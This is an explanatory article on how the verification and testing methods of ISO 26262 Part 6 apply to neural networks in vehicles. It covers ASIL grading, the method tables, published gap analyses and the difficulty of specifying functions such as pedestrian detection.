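# Applicability of ISO 26262 Part 6 Software Verification Methods to Neural Networks

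## What does ISO 26262 Part 6 require, and how does a trained network differ from ordinary software?

ISO 26262 is the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles. It deals with harm caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical or electronic systems, such as brakes engaging on their own or power steering cutting out in a bend. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adapted it from IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, and published a first edition in 2011 and a second in 2018. Part 6 covers how a manufacturer specifies, designs, writes and tests software. Much of the detail is in tables of methods, graded by the risk of the function the software performs.

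Programmers write most of that software by hand or generate it from a model. But vehicles now also use neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on examples, for driver assistance and automated driving tasks such as finding pedestrians in a camera image. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) pointed out in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that the standard was not designed with such components in mind. Since then, engineers have been working out which of its methods still apply.

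ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the second edition of Part 6, excludes the "nominal performance" of a system. A camera system that runs as designed but misses a pedestrian in fog has not malfunctioned. This shortfall is called a functional insufficiency, and a companion standard, ISO 21448, covers it. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) found that a draft of ISO 21448 relied on hazard analysis and vehicle-level testing and had no software rules comparable to those of Part 6.

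### From a hazard down to a line of code, and back up

Automatic emergency braking makes a convenient example. The function tracks objects ahead by radar and brakes when a collision is near. Suppose it brakes hard on a clear motorway and the car behind runs into the vehicle. In the hazard analysis, which belongs to Part 3 of the standard, engineers rate this event on three scales:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
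- Exposure runs from E0 to E4. It measures how often a vehicle is in the situation, here motorway driving, and not how often the malfunction happens.
- Controllability runs from C0 to C3, where C3 means that drivers could hardly prevent the harm or could not prevent it at all.

The three ratings together give the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (lowest) to D (highest), which sets how much rigour the safety requirement needs. Ansys' *Efficient Development of Safe Automotive Software with ISO 26262 and ASPICE* (2022), a tool vendor's handbook that reprints many of the standard's tables, shows the full grid. The three digits add up to 10 for ASIL D, 9 for C, 8 for B and 7 for A. An event with a lower sum, or a zero on any scale, needs only ordinary quality management.

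If the team rates the phantom braking S3, E4 and C2 because it expects that a driver behind can normally brake in time, the ratings sum to 9, which gives ASIL C. A team that doubted the driver could brake in time would choose C3 and reach ASIL D, which only one of the 36 combinations produces. Two competent teams could therefore judge the same hazard differently and assign it different levels, and the level governs all the work that follows.

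The team next writes a safety goal, a top-level requirement such as "the vehicle shall not brake hard when the road ahead is clear", and assigns the ASIL to it. The team refines the goal into functional requirements, then technical requirements for particular parts of the system, then hardware and software requirements. Each requirement inherits its parent's ASIL, unless the team splits a requirement across independent elements under Part 9.

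Part 6 covers development from the software requirements onward. In Ansys's braking example, one requirement concerns the radar tracker, which keeps a list of objects ahead. The tracker must add a new object when a cluster of radar points matches none already on the list. A cluster matches an object if their centres are no more than a fixed distance apart. This rule determines whether any two positions match, so a programmer can write code from it and a colleague can check the code against it. Architects assign the requirement to a software unit, the smallest piece that developers design and test separately, and a programmer implements the unit.

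Testing then starts with the individual unit. A tester gives it one cluster exactly at the limiting distance, one just inside and one just outside. Part 6 highly recommends testing boundary values like these at ASIL C (2018, Table 8). Next, the team connects the tracker to the braking controller and tests them together. It then loads the complete software onto the target hardware and tests it against the software safety requirements. Tests of the whole system and vehicle follow under Part 4.

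Engineers draw this sequence as a V. The left arm goes down from requirements through architecture to code, and the right arm goes up through the tests. Each test checks the software against the specification at the same height on the left. Reviewers also check each refinement on the left arm against the level above it. This approach requires a specification at every level, and it is doubtful that a function learned from examples has one at every level.

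### Rigour in place of a failure rate

Engineers following ISO 26262 use probabilities to assess random hardware failures, which occur unpredictably in physical parts. Part 6 contains no such calculation for software, which does not wear out. Software faults are systematic, meaning each has a definite cause in the design or development process and is triggered every time by the same input in the same state.

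Salay and Czarnecki describe the idea behind Part 6 as a "safety assurance principle": developers who work with adequate rigour reduce the remaining risk from software failure to an acceptable level. The ASIL determines how much rigour is adequate. Salay and Czarnecki count 83 methods in the 2011 edition. Among these, coding and design rules prevent faults, verification and testing find them, and fault tolerance keeps those that remain from causing harm.

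The safety assurance principle generalises from experience with programmed software, and compliance does not prove that a given program is free of faults. Developers of neural networks expect errors, measure the error rate and try to lower it, whereas the principle does not involve measuring it.

### How to read a method table

A method table lists methods in rows and the four ASILs in columns. These are six of the fourteen rows of the 2018 edition's Table 7, on verifying a software unit:

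| Row | Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Walk-through | ++ | + | o | o |
| 1c | Inspection | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| 1e | Formal verification | o | o | + | + |
| 1h | Static code analysis | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| 1j | Requirements-based test | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| 1l | Fault injection test | + | + | + | ++ |

Two plus signs mean "highly recommended", one means "recommended", and the letter o means that the standard makes no recommendation for or against the method. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in a stated set, is rated o at ASIL A and B. It is recommended at C and D, but not highly recommended at any level. Walk-throughs are still allowed at C and D, where they are rated o, but inspection, a stricter form of review, is rated higher.

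Row labels determine how a team selects methods from a table, and neither "recommended" nor "highly recommended" means "mandatory". A plain number (1, 2, 3) marks a consecutive entry, and all recommended and highly recommended methods with such labels apply. A number with a letter (1a, 1b, 1c) marks an alternative entry. The team chooses an appropriate combination of alternative entries, should prefer methods with the higher mark, and must give a rationale that its choice meets the requirement the table serves. Every row of Table 7 is an alternative entry.

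Salay and colleagues mistakenly write that an ASIL D item "would also require" independent parallel redundancy. The row they rely on has two plus signs, but it is only an alternative entry.

The team must meet the requirement behind the table. For Table 7, this means providing evidence that, among other things, the unit meets its requirements, the code matches the design and the unit contains no unintended functions. A team may also depart from a requirement itself if it can argue that the departure is acceptable and someone evaluates the argument under Part 2.

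NVIDIA's *Traceability to ISO 26262* goes through the 2018 clauses one by one for software written in SPARK, a programming language designed for formal proof. The standard recommends pair programming, in which two people write code together, at every ASIL. NVIDIA says it does not use this method because its engineers live in different places, more of them work from home, and they write and read code at different speeds. It does use formal verification wherever it reasonably can, although the standard gives that method only a single plus.

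The 2018 edition also loosened the wording. For consecutive entries, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011) required teams to apply all methods as recommended and to justify any method from outside the list. The 2018 edition still requires a reason for a substitute, but a team that can show it meets the requirement without some of the listed methods need not separately justify omitting them. For alternative entries, it also accepts a rationale based on a single method. Both editions specify that the tables imply no bias against unlisted methods, which leaves room for techniques not considered when the tables were written.

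### Two editions, two sets of table numbers

ISO confirmed the 2018 edition in 2024, so it remains current, and a third edition is in preparation. The best-known analyses of Part 6 for machine learning, however, use the 2011 edition's table numbers, which differ from the 2018 numbers after Table 3.

| Subject | 2011 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling and coding guidelines | 1 | 1 |
| Notations for the architecture | 2 | 2 |
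| Principles for the architecture | 3 | 3 |
| Error detection mechanisms | 4 | no table |
| Error handling mechanisms | 5 | no table |
| Verification of the architecture | 6 | 4 |
| Notations for unit design | 7 | 5 |
| Principles for unit design and implementation | 8 | 6 |
| Verification of unit design and implementation | 9 | 7 |
| Unit testing methods | 10 | 7 |
| Deriving unit test cases | 11 | 8 |
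| Structural coverage of units | 12 | 9 |
| Integration testing (2018: verification of integration) | 13 | 10 |
| Deriving integration test cases | 14 | 11 |
| Structural coverage of the architecture | 15 | 12 |
| Test environments | 16 | 13 |
| Tests of the embedded software | no table | 14 |
| Deriving test cases for the embedded software | no table | 15 |

Most of the confusion comes from the merger of the old Tables 9 and 10 into the new Table 7. In papers that use the 2011 numbers, "Table 9" refers to reviews and static analysis, but Table 9 in the current edition lists code coverage metrics. The old tables held eight and five methods, and the new Table 7 has fourteen because the committee added pair-programming.

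The committee removed the two tables on error detection and error handling, moved their lists of mechanisms into notes, and left the choice of mechanism to each team's safety analysis. According to a Korean trade press account, *ISO 26262 제2판 주요 개정 내용 및 의미(2)* (2019), the reason was that a fixed list of mechanisms will not necessarily work against software faults, which are systematic.

### How a network learns and runs

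A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, forms weighted sums and passes each sum through a simple fixed function:

hₖ = σ(Wₖ hₖ₋₁ + bₖ)

Here hₖ₋₁ is the list of numbers that enters layer k, and hₖ is the list that leaves it. Wₖ is a grid of weights and bₖ is a list of biases. σ is often the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. With inputs 1 and 2, weights 0.8 and −0.5, and a bias of 0.1, the sum is −0.1, so this σ outputs 0. The first layer receives the raw input, such as the pixels of an image, and the last layer outputs the result, such as a score for "pedestrian".

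No programmer chooses the weights and biases. In supervised learning, the kind that most of the safety literature discusses, developers collect examples and label each with the right answer. Training usually begins with random weights. A training program runs some examples through the network and measures with a loss function L how far the outputs lie from the labels. It then works out how the loss changes with each weight and bias and moves all of them a small step in the direction that lowers it:

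θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here, θ stands for all the weights and biases, and η is the step size. The program repeats this update many thousands of times. The developers then freeze the weights and biases, and the resulting trained network does not change in use.

### Data, parameters and inference code

Three artefacts come out of this work, and Part 6 fits them very unequally.

The inference code, which loads the weights and biases and computes the layers, is ordinary software. A few nested loops can compute the formula above, and the same loops work for both a pedestrian detector and a road-sign reader. Salay and colleagues therefore call the layers a "generic execution layer." They add that a random change to a connection in a running network is a conventional fault in the underlying software, which existing methods cover.

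A network's parameters (its weights and biases) determine what it does. A single layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has 1,001,000 of them. Unlike the tracker's limiting distance, none of them has a meaning that an engineer could look up in a requirement. Salay and colleagues note that retraining on the same data may produce quite different values, even if the two networks behave alike, so a team can carry little over from one safety assessment to the next.

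Annex C of Part 6 covers calibration data, meaning numbers outside a program that control its behavior. It requires evidence that these data meet their requirements at the relevant ASIL, and it includes measures against unintended changes. A network's parameters nominally fit this description. The measures against unintended changes would detect a weight altered by memory corruption, but not one that training had set badly. Evidence that the values are correct depends on having requirements to check them against.

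The method tables have no counterpart to the data used to train and test a network. Developers usually divide these data into a training set, a validation set for choosing settings such as the number of layers, and a held-back test set for estimating the error rate. Any such collection is incomplete. The situations that matter most for safety tend to be rare, so even a collection that mirrors everyday traffic can contain too few of them. The measured error rate is a statistical estimate and may differ from the error rate on the road.

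Whether a method applies depends largely on which artefact is being verified. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018) treats a deep network as one software unit and identifies inspection and code coverage as requirements that will need special treatment. Both are routine for the inference code. A reviewer can read its loops in an afternoon, and a test suite can execute every line of them without revealing whether the network recognises a pedestrian.

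## What did the table-by-table analyses find overall?

Several groups have gone through the method tables row by row to see which methods still apply when a trained network replaces a program, and their overall results seem hard to reconcile. Salay and colleagues found that about 40% of the techniques for software units do not apply to machine learning. ISO/IEC (2024) marked most techniques in the tables of the parent standard, IEC 61508, as applicable. *Safely Entering the Deep* concluded that the car industry probably needs new standards. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each group counted and assumed.

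### Sorting the unit-level techniques

Salay and colleagues first searched all ten parts of the 2011 edition for places where a machine-learned component would need different treatment from a programmed one. They found five problem areas, not all of them serious, in the hazard analysis of Part 3 and the software development of Part 6. For instance, they argue that failure analysis can stay much the same, because a training mistake can only cause a wrong output for some input, which is also how most programs fail.

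The fifth area was the required techniques. The researchers counted 75 in Part 6, of which 34 concern the individual unit and 41 concern the architecture, the integration of units and the finished software. They assumed that engineers would still program the architecture and use machine learning only inside units, so their published percentages cover the 34 unit-level techniques. A network that maps camera pixels directly to steering commands would break this assumption, and the researchers recommend that the standard not encourage such designs.

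In the table-by-table analyses, the 34 techniques fall into three groups. Techniques in the first group work unchanged. Most are black-box techniques, such as boundary value analysis, which a tester can use without knowing how the unit works inside. Techniques in the second group need adapting. These include walk-throughs, because a reviewer cannot read a network's parameters like code. Techniques in the third group have no counterpart in a trained model. For example, Part 6 discourages programmers from using the same variable name more than once, but a network's parameters have no variable names.

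About 40% of the 34 techniques (13 or 14) ended up in the third group. The share was about the same among techniques with at least one plus sign and among those with two.

A raw count of the techniques that don't apply can mislead, because it gives every technique equal weight. Ten of the 34 techniques are design principles for writing code, such as avoiding recursion and limiting the use of pointers (2011, Table 8). Salay and Czarnecki later judged this whole table not applicable. If the 2017 sorting did the same, these ten account for most of the techniques lost. Losing the rule against recursion hardly matters for safety, because a network's parameters contain no recursion, but being unable to inspect the implementation would matter a great deal. Several of the design principles do have a purpose that carries over, which is to make an implementation readable. Salay and Czarnecki call the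 lack of accepted principles that would do this for machine learning a gap in safety assurance.

The results looked better overall for highly recommended techniques, many of which carried over unchanged. But the share that did so varied widely between ASILs and came mostly from the lower ones, where the risk is smallest.

Salay and colleagues blame a bias toward imperative languages such as C and Java, in which a program is a sequence of commands. They point out that the same bias makes it hard to accept functional or logic programming, though both are mature. They propose that the standard state the purpose of each technique. For example, the rule about variable names exists to prevent confusion that could hide bugs, so the standard could instead call for any accepted technique that makes an implementation clearer. This would remove the bias, but somebody would still have to establish which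 techniques make a neural network clearer.

### The longer list

Salay and Czarnecki counted 83 methods a year later, eight more than the first study. Table 1 of the 2011 edition has eight topics for coding guidelines, and the other methods Salay and Czarnecki counted add up to 75. The two studies therefore seem to have used the same rows, except that the first omitted the coding guidelines.

The second study went further than sorting. Salay and Czarnecki took each Part 6 requirement, asked what it would mean for a learned component and proposed a change where it did not fit. They rewrote three requirements and added twelve. They also gave explicit verdicts on nine tables, which hold 52 of the 83 methods:

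| 2011 table | Subject | Methods | Verdict for machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coding guidelines | 8 | Generally not applicable |
| 4 | Error detection | 6 | Applicable, some only as far as a partial specification reaches |
| 5 | Error handling | 4 | Applicable |
| 7 | Notations for unit design | 4 | Generally applicable, but not yet standardised |
| 8 | Principles for unit design | 10 | Not applicable |
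| 9 | Verification of units | 8 | Generally applicable, but depends heavily on interpretability |
| 10 | Unit testing | 5 | Generally applicable, with some adaptation |
| 11 | Deriving unit test cases | 4 | Applicable, given a partial specification |
| 12 | Structural coverage | 3 | Not directly applicable, but similar metrics could serve the purpose |

The remaining 31 methods deal with architecture, integration and the complete software. Salay and Czarnecki say little about these methods because they again assumed a conventional architecture around the learned component. The two most negative verdicts cover 18 methods, all of them rules for writing source code. Verification and testing methods are more applicable, but only if engineers have some kind of specification and can interpret the model.

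### What a missing specification or an unreadable model costs

Salay and Czarnecki tried to put a number on those two conditions. Nobody can completely specify what a pedestrian looks like, and nobody can see from a network's parameters how it recognises one. To find out how much each problem costs, they computed one score for verification methods and another for testing methods at each ASIL *a*:

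S(a) = Σ C(m) · R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

Both sums run over all methods *m* of the given type. R is the strength of the recommendation, which is 0 for a method marked o, 1 for a single plus and 2 for a double plus. C is 1 if engineers can still use the method under the assumed condition and 0 if they cannot. The score is the share of recommended methods that remain usable, with highly recommended methods counting double.

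In the table of error handling mechanisms (2011, Table 5), static recovery and correcting codes have one plus each at ASIL D, while graceful degradation and independent parallel redundancy have two each. The weights add up to 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 6. Salay and Czarnecki consider all four mechanisms usable with learned components, which gives 6/6 = 1.

Now suppose that a team cannot make its redundant networks independent, perhaps because it trained them on the same data and they make the same mistakes. Redundancy drops out, and the score falls to 4/6, or 0.67. A plain count of methods would have given 3/4. At ASIL B redundancy has only an o, so the same loss would leave the score at 1. (This is only an exercise in the arithmetic. The published scores cover verification and testing, and error handling belongs to fault tolerance.)

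These are the published results, averaged over the four ASILs:

| Assumption | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but an interpretable model | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but no interpretability | 0.26 | 0.97 |

The scores hardly differ between ASILs, with a standard deviation of 0.03 at most. A lack of interpretability barely affects testing, because testers mostly compare outputs with expected outputs and don't need to examine the implementation. However, the lack of interpretability removes about three quarters of verification, much of which involves people or tools examining the implementation.

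A missing specification rules out about half of each. Some reviews are still possible, such as Salay and Czarnecki's example of a walk-through of a pedestrian classifier. They argue that any reviewer could spot bad logic because everyone is an expert on recognising pedestrians. This only works if the reviewer can follow the classifier's logic.

A network that finds pedestrians in camera images usually lacks both a specification and interpretability, a case Salay and Czarnecki did not score. Their figures still give an upper limit if we assume that losing either one never makes an unusable method usable. Any method that works with neither would then also work when only one is missing, so the combined score cannot exceed the lower figure in each column. The score is therefore at most 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing.

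For testing, the missing specification removes 0.48 of the weight and the missing interpretability removes 0.03, so together they should remove at most 0.51 and leave at least 0.49. This assumes that no method works with either a specification or a readable model alone but fails when both are missing. Finding boundary values might break this assumption, because a tester could find them in the requirements or by reading the model, but not without either. For verification, the same calculation gives no useful minimum, because the separate losses of 0.50 and 0.74 add up to more than 1, and possibly no weight would remain.

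These scores don't measure degrees of compliance. Since many rows are alternatives, a team could lose three quarters of the methods and still have enough, or lose a single one that supplies evidence no other method does. The formula doesn't account for this, or for how much applying a method would reveal about a network.

Salay and Czarnecki also score the methods as if a team either has a specification or has none. Their verdicts in the longer table instead assume a partial specification, which is a formal constraint that every correct output must meet but that does not determine every output. They can therefore call unit testing "generally applicable" and also calculate that about half of testing is lost without a specification.

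### The tables of the parent standard

Annex A of ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI, contains a similar analysis of the software part of IEC 61508. The tables in IEC 61508 share many techniques with those in Part 6 but are not identical, so the results apply to Part 6 only by analogy.

The annex has 19 tables that pair each technique with a comment, most often that the technique is applicable to AI elements "as well". Nine of the ten techniques in the table on module testing and integration have this comment. ISO/IEC considers the tenth, formal verification, possible to some degree but hardly possible for a whole AI system.

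The comments are more qualified where a technique concerns source code. Here ISO/IEC separates elements that do not depend on the use case, such as the CUDA C++ libraries (code that runs on graphics processors), from those that do, which are the models. Coding standards are applicable to the libraries but "very difficult" for the models. This distinction is close to the one between inference code and parameters, and it makes the annex's overall assessment less favorable than its repeated use of "applicable" suggests.

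A note at the start of the annex further limits its verdicts to AI elements that engineers can already develop in compliance with existing functional safety standards. ISO/IEC therefore assumed much of what the other analyses examined. Its own automotive example, a deep network that processes camera images, falls outside this group, so the annex does not establish that the same methods would work for a pedestrian detector. One comment in the annex does use pedestrian detection to explain why requirements for a model can be hard to write, since somebody would have to define every kind of pedestrian, including a person in a wheelchair.

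Stateless software design is the only technique rejected outright. ISO/IEC calls it "not appropriate" for AI elements and gives no reason. Stateless software keeps no information between runs, so its output depends only on the current input. This makes testing easier, because testers don't need to repeat the same input after many different sequences of earlier inputs.

An ordinary feedforward network, in which data pass once from the first layer to the last, fits this description. The neuron in the earlier example, which output 0 for the inputs 1 and 2, will do so on every run, whatever inputs came before. Its stored parameters are constants, like the entries in a lookup table, and hold no information about earlier inputs.

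In a recurrent network, the same two inputs can give different results depending on the neuron's previous output. Suppose the neuron also adds half of its previous output to the sum. If the previous output was 0, the result is still 0. If it was 1, the sum becomes −0.1 + 0.5 = 0.4, and the output is also 0.4.

The rejection therefore makes sense for recurrent networks and models that keep learning in use, but is wrong for a feedforward network with fixed parameters. ISO/IEC may have been thinking of continued learning, since the comment on another technique mentions weights that change as an individual robot learns. One doubtful row in 19 tables matters little, but most of the other verdicts also lack a stated reason, which makes them hard to check.

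ISO has also published its own gap analysis of ISO 26262 for machine learning, in Annex C of ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024).

### Interviews, surveys and literature reviews

Henriksson, Borg and Englund (2018), in *Automotive safety and machine learning*, instead drew on interviews and workshop discussions with people who have to apply the standard. They looked for the most critical gaps between ISO 26262 and the way developers build machine learning. They reported three adaptations that they considered critically needed, and described the work as the first steps of a larger project. Henriksson (2020) lists the interviews and workshop discussions among his contributions in a later thesis.

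*Safely Entering the Deep*, which Borg and Englund also worked on, drew on more evidence: six workshops with Swedish companies, a review of 64 papers and a survey of 49 practitioners in the summer of 2017. Twenty of the practitioners worked mainly in the automotive industry and 14 in aerospace. Twenty-nine agreed that their organisations found it particularly difficult to verify and validate features based on machine learning, and only ten thought their organisations were well prepared. The team recruited respondents through its own network and LinkedIn groups, and none claimed to be an expert in machine learning. These figures are better evidence of unease among safety engineers than of what the methods can do.

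None of the solutions in the 64 papers covered by the literature review addressed how to specify requirements for a learned component, although half of both verification and testing is lost without them. Researchers had most often proposed formal methods, control theory and probabilistic methods, all of which need some statement of what the component should do. The practitioners preferred simulated test cases, which 18 of them rated "extremely promising". The review is now old, and later work has paid more attention to partial specifications.

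The workshop participants also asked whether a network should count as a single software unit or as a larger component, which affects the percentages. Salay and colleagues treated it as a unit. If it is a component made of several units, the tables on architecture and integration also apply, and the 34 techniques in their analysis are no longer the full list.

*Safely Entering the Deep* concludes that ISO 26262 "largely contravenes the nature of DNNs" (deep neural networks) and that new standards will probably be needed to fill the gap. Its support for the Waterloo results is not fully independent, because the Swedish team cites a version of the Waterloo analysis for the claim that source code reviews are "not applicable". That claim is stronger than the 2017 finding that walk-throughs need adapting.

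ISO has since chosen something in between with ISO/PAS 8800, a new document that tailors and extends the older standards. In the first phase of their master's thesis, *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) interviewed twelve industry professionals and researchers. They found that some practitioners knew ISO/PAS 8800, but organisations largely lacked formal frameworks for conforming to it.

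Serna, Diemert and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Gap between ISO 26262 and Machine Learning*, worked in the opposite direction. They started with techniques from the machine learning literature and matched them to the phases of the V-model where the techniques might help meet the standard's requirements. They complained that researchers had produced many separate techniques but little guidance on using them to support a safety standard. Such a mapping can help identify replacements for methods that fail, but it cannot establish whether a replacement is good enough, since a technique may belong to the right phase and still provide weak evidence.

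### Why the results differ

The rule on limited use of pointers appears in both Part 6 (2011, Table 8) and IEC 61508. A pointer is a variable that holds a memory address, and careless use can corrupt data. Salay and Czarnecki rejected the whole table that contains this rule, while ISO/IEC considered the rule applicable to libraries and very difficult to apply to models. These findings don't really conflict, because Salay and Czarnecki assessed only the learned part, while ISO/IEC also assessed the software that runs it. The inference code may contain pointers, which a programmer can limit, but the parameters contain none.

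Whether requirements-based testing applies depends on how complete the analyst assumes the specification is. If it is complete, the method applies unchanged. If it is partial, the method covers only the stated properties, and if there is no specification, there is nothing to test against. ISO/IEC more or less assumed a complete specification by restricting its annex to elements that already fit existing standards. Salay and Czarnecki used the cases of a complete specification and no specification for their scores, and the case of a partial specification for their verdicts.

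The row-by-row analyses mostly assess whether an engineer could carry out a method. Fault injection easily meets that standard because an engineer can change some of a network's weights at random and observe the effect, and both Waterloo studies classify it as applicable. The companies in the Swedish workshops instead wanted to know how to take a system with a deep network to a certification body, and whether the body would accept the evidence.

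## Can a function learned from examples be given a specification?

Much of the trouble with the method tables comes from the V-model, in which engineers check each level of a design against the level above. In 2012, Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues at TÜV SÜD and Bosch argued in *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems* that this check does not work for functions that must recognise objects. Salay and Czarnecki later identified this problem as one of two main obstacles to using machine learning under Part 6.

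### A gap in the chain of refinements

Each step down the V relies on knowledge of the world. For example, engineers might refine the safety goal that an emergency brake must not activate unintentionally into a testable requirement that it must not activate if the system detects no obstacle. This assumes that braking without an obstacle is always unintended. Spanfelner and colleagues call the knowledge behind such a step a "deductive model". If the model is complete, a reviewer can check whether the lower requirement preserves the upper one.

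Deductive models are often crude. Airbag engineers commonly define an accident as an acceleration above some threshold in a certain direction. In a case that reached Germany's Federal Court of Justice in 2009, a pothole produced such an acceleration, and the airbag fired and led to an accident. The rule was too simple, but it classified every acceleration, and engineers could study its errors before they built anything.

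Engineers have no such rule for recognising objects. They have samples, perhaps thousands of hours of labelled driving, which cover a tiny part of all possible situations. Spanfelner and colleagues call this an "underspecified" model. Developers complete the model by training it, so the rule connecting the safety goal to the software appears only after the design work it should have guided.

This leaves a gap in the V between the safety goals, which concern braking and collisions, and the software requirements, which describe only a general-purpose learning program. Unit tests can show that "neurons behave like neurons", as Spanfelner and colleagues put it, but not whether the vehicle meets its safety goals.

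Salay and colleagues added a reason why more work on the requirements might not close the gap. A vehicle in traffic has to recognise human categories such as "pedestrian". They cited psychological research suggesting that rules capture such categories only in part and that people also need examples.

Salay and colleagues infer from the left arm of the V that Part 6 assumes a complete specification. The clause on software units (2011, 8.4.3) could be read as demanding less, because it asks for a description "to the level of detail necessary for their implementation", and developers can implement a pedestrian detector from examples alone. But Part 6 requires the description for judging the detector as well as building it, and a description good enough for building it may still be useless for judging it. Salay and Czarnecki accordingly concluded that a learned component cannot directly satisfy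 the clause.

### Why a training set is not a specification

A training set is at most a partial specification, because it gives correct outputs only for the inputs it contains. By contrast, the radar tracker's matching rule from the earlier example gives an answer for any two positions, including ones nobody has recorded. Even a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 brightness levels has 256^10,000 possible values, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Most of these are noise, but there are still far too many images of roads to collect.

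The examples may also be unrepresentative. *PCICF* (2025), a paper on classifying pedestrian crossings, cites a case from ISO 21448 in which a detection algorithm ignores a skateboarder who moves faster than the pedestrians in its training data. No written requirement limited pedestrians to walking pace. Checking the detector against the same data would not expose the mistake, because the data contain nobody moving that fast.

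Agreement with the training set is also weak evidence, because the network is trained to produce that agreement. Spanfelner and colleagues call the result "correct by construction" with respect to the examples. They illustrate this with a straight line fitted to points from a sine curve. For instance, the line y = x differs from sin x by less than 0.005 at x = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, but at x = 3 the line gives 3 and the sine is about 0.14. Held-back test points between 0.1 and 0.3 would not reveal the problem either.

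Replacing a specification with data also makes it harder to address risks one at a time. In ordinary development, engineers usually give each risk its own countermeasure and test each countermeasure separately. ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) points out that a trained network loses this separation. Developers who add night-time images to reduce one risk can't be certain that the images will reduce it, and the images may change how the network handles other risks.

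Spanfelner and colleagues argue that failing to detect a pedestrian is not strictly a software fault, because any implementation that handles the examples correctly is correct. Judged against the safety goal, however, it is a systematic error, because someone chose the wrong kind of function or too few samples. They wanted the second edition of ISO 26262 to cover such insufficiencies, but it does not.

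### Defining a pedestrian by its parts

Salay and Czarnecki tried to write a definition anyway. An object is a pedestrian, they suggest, if it has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, appropriately connected, and is standing. They intend this only as a sufficient condition. Anything that meets it is very probably a pedestrian, but a person in a wheelchair or with one arm does not meet it. In logical notation, with *I* as the image, it becomes:

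Ped(I) ≡ Object(I) ∧ ∃ l, l′, t, a, a′, h ∈ I · Leg(l) ∧ Leg(l′) ∧ Torso(t) ∧ Arm(a) ∧ Arm(a′) ∧ Head(h) ∧ Connected(l, l′, t, a, a′) ∧ l ≠ l′ ∧ a ≠ a′

The formula omits the standing posture and does not require the head to be attached to anything. Those errors are easy to fix, but a program applying the formula must first decide which pixels are a leg, and "leg" is no easier to specify than "pedestrian". Defining a leg by its thigh, knee and foot would mean specifying those words too. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. The definition explains some terms by others without relating any of them to the numbers the camera produces. The tracker's rule doesn't have this problem, because a program can calculate centres and distances directly from radar coordinates.

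One proposal is to use a specification language closer to images. A deformable part model, for example, can represent a body as a jointed wire frame, which a program can compare with the pixels and a person can inspect. But developers still train part of such a model from examples, so the grounding still comes from data, although in pieces that a reviewer can understand. Partial specifications don't have to define the whole category, but their terms also need grounding.

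### Programming what can be specified

If some functions can be completely specified, engineers could reserve machine learning for the rest. Salay and Czarnecki propose a "decision gate" at the start of software development, where the team must assess whether a programmed component could acceptably meet a safety requirement. If it could, the team must program the component rather than use machine learning.

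Salay and Czarnecki argue that "Detect all pedestrians within 10 meters" cannot be completely specified, but that "Detect obstacles within 10 meters" can, because radar, laser sensors and signal processing can find an obstacle without identifying it. A vehicle that avoids every obstacle also avoids every pedestrian, so the stricter requirement can replace the original one. They note an exception when the vehicle cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles, because it must then identify which one is a pedestrian.

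"Obstacle" is somewhat harder to specify than this suggests. Spanfelner and colleagues describe a radar-based emergency brake that may mistake a drinks can or a gully cover for a car, partly because the radar does not measure height. Engineers can define an obstacle by a threshold on the sensor readings, but, like the airbag solution, this gives a complete rule that is sometimes wrong. It is still an improvement, because a reviewer can check code against a threshold, and engineers can look for cans and potholes in advance.

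The obstacle requirement is also stricter only about avoiding collisions with people. The earlier braking example had the opposite safety goal, to prevent hard braking on a clear road, and a detector that reacts to every can makes such braking more likely. Spanfelner and colleagues mention restricting the brake to moving objects, which would exclude cans and gully covers but also pedestrians who are standing still.

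A vehicle sometimes needs to classify an obstacle as well as detect it. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) quotes a finding on a fatal crash in which self-driving software classified a pedestrian as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, and its predictions of the pedestrian's path also varied. A programmed obstacle detector might have reported something in the way throughout. But to predict where an obstacle will be in two seconds, the vehicle must either classify it or allow for movement in any direction.

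The gate is probably most useful for dividing a component. For example, a team can program the obstacle detection and leave only recognizing pedestrians to a network. Part 6 also limits software safety requirements to functions whose failure could violate a higher-level safety requirement. In Salay and Czarnecki's example, a network draws boxes around objects and labels them. If only the boxes matter for safety, the labels do not need the same rigour.

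### Measurable requirements from machinery and human sight

Factories already have standards for detecting people near dangerous machines. ISO/IEC cites IEC 61496 and another IEC specification as examples of how to define a person-detection function, break it down into software functions and trace them. A requirement might be that a certain number of pixels or measurement samples return a value within a specified tolerance. This requirement applies whatever technology produces the value, including a neural network.

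Such a requirement replaces the word "person" with a measurement. This probably works better in a factory, where the operator can control what else enters the guarded area, than on a road. Spanfelner and colleagues concluded that carmakers could not directly apply one part of the standard, IEC 61496-4-2. They preferred to borrow its format, with standard tests for each sensor technology that engineers would extend for each product.

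Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, used human performance as the reference instead. Their principle is that a change to an image that does not affect people's judgement should not affect the network's either. One of their two requirements is:

accuracy on altered images with Δ ≤ t  ≥  accuracy on original images

Δ measures, from 0 to 1, how much an alteration visibly degrades the image, and *t* is the largest degradation people tolerate. The other requirement compares the network's answers before and after the alteration, so it can be checked without correct labels.

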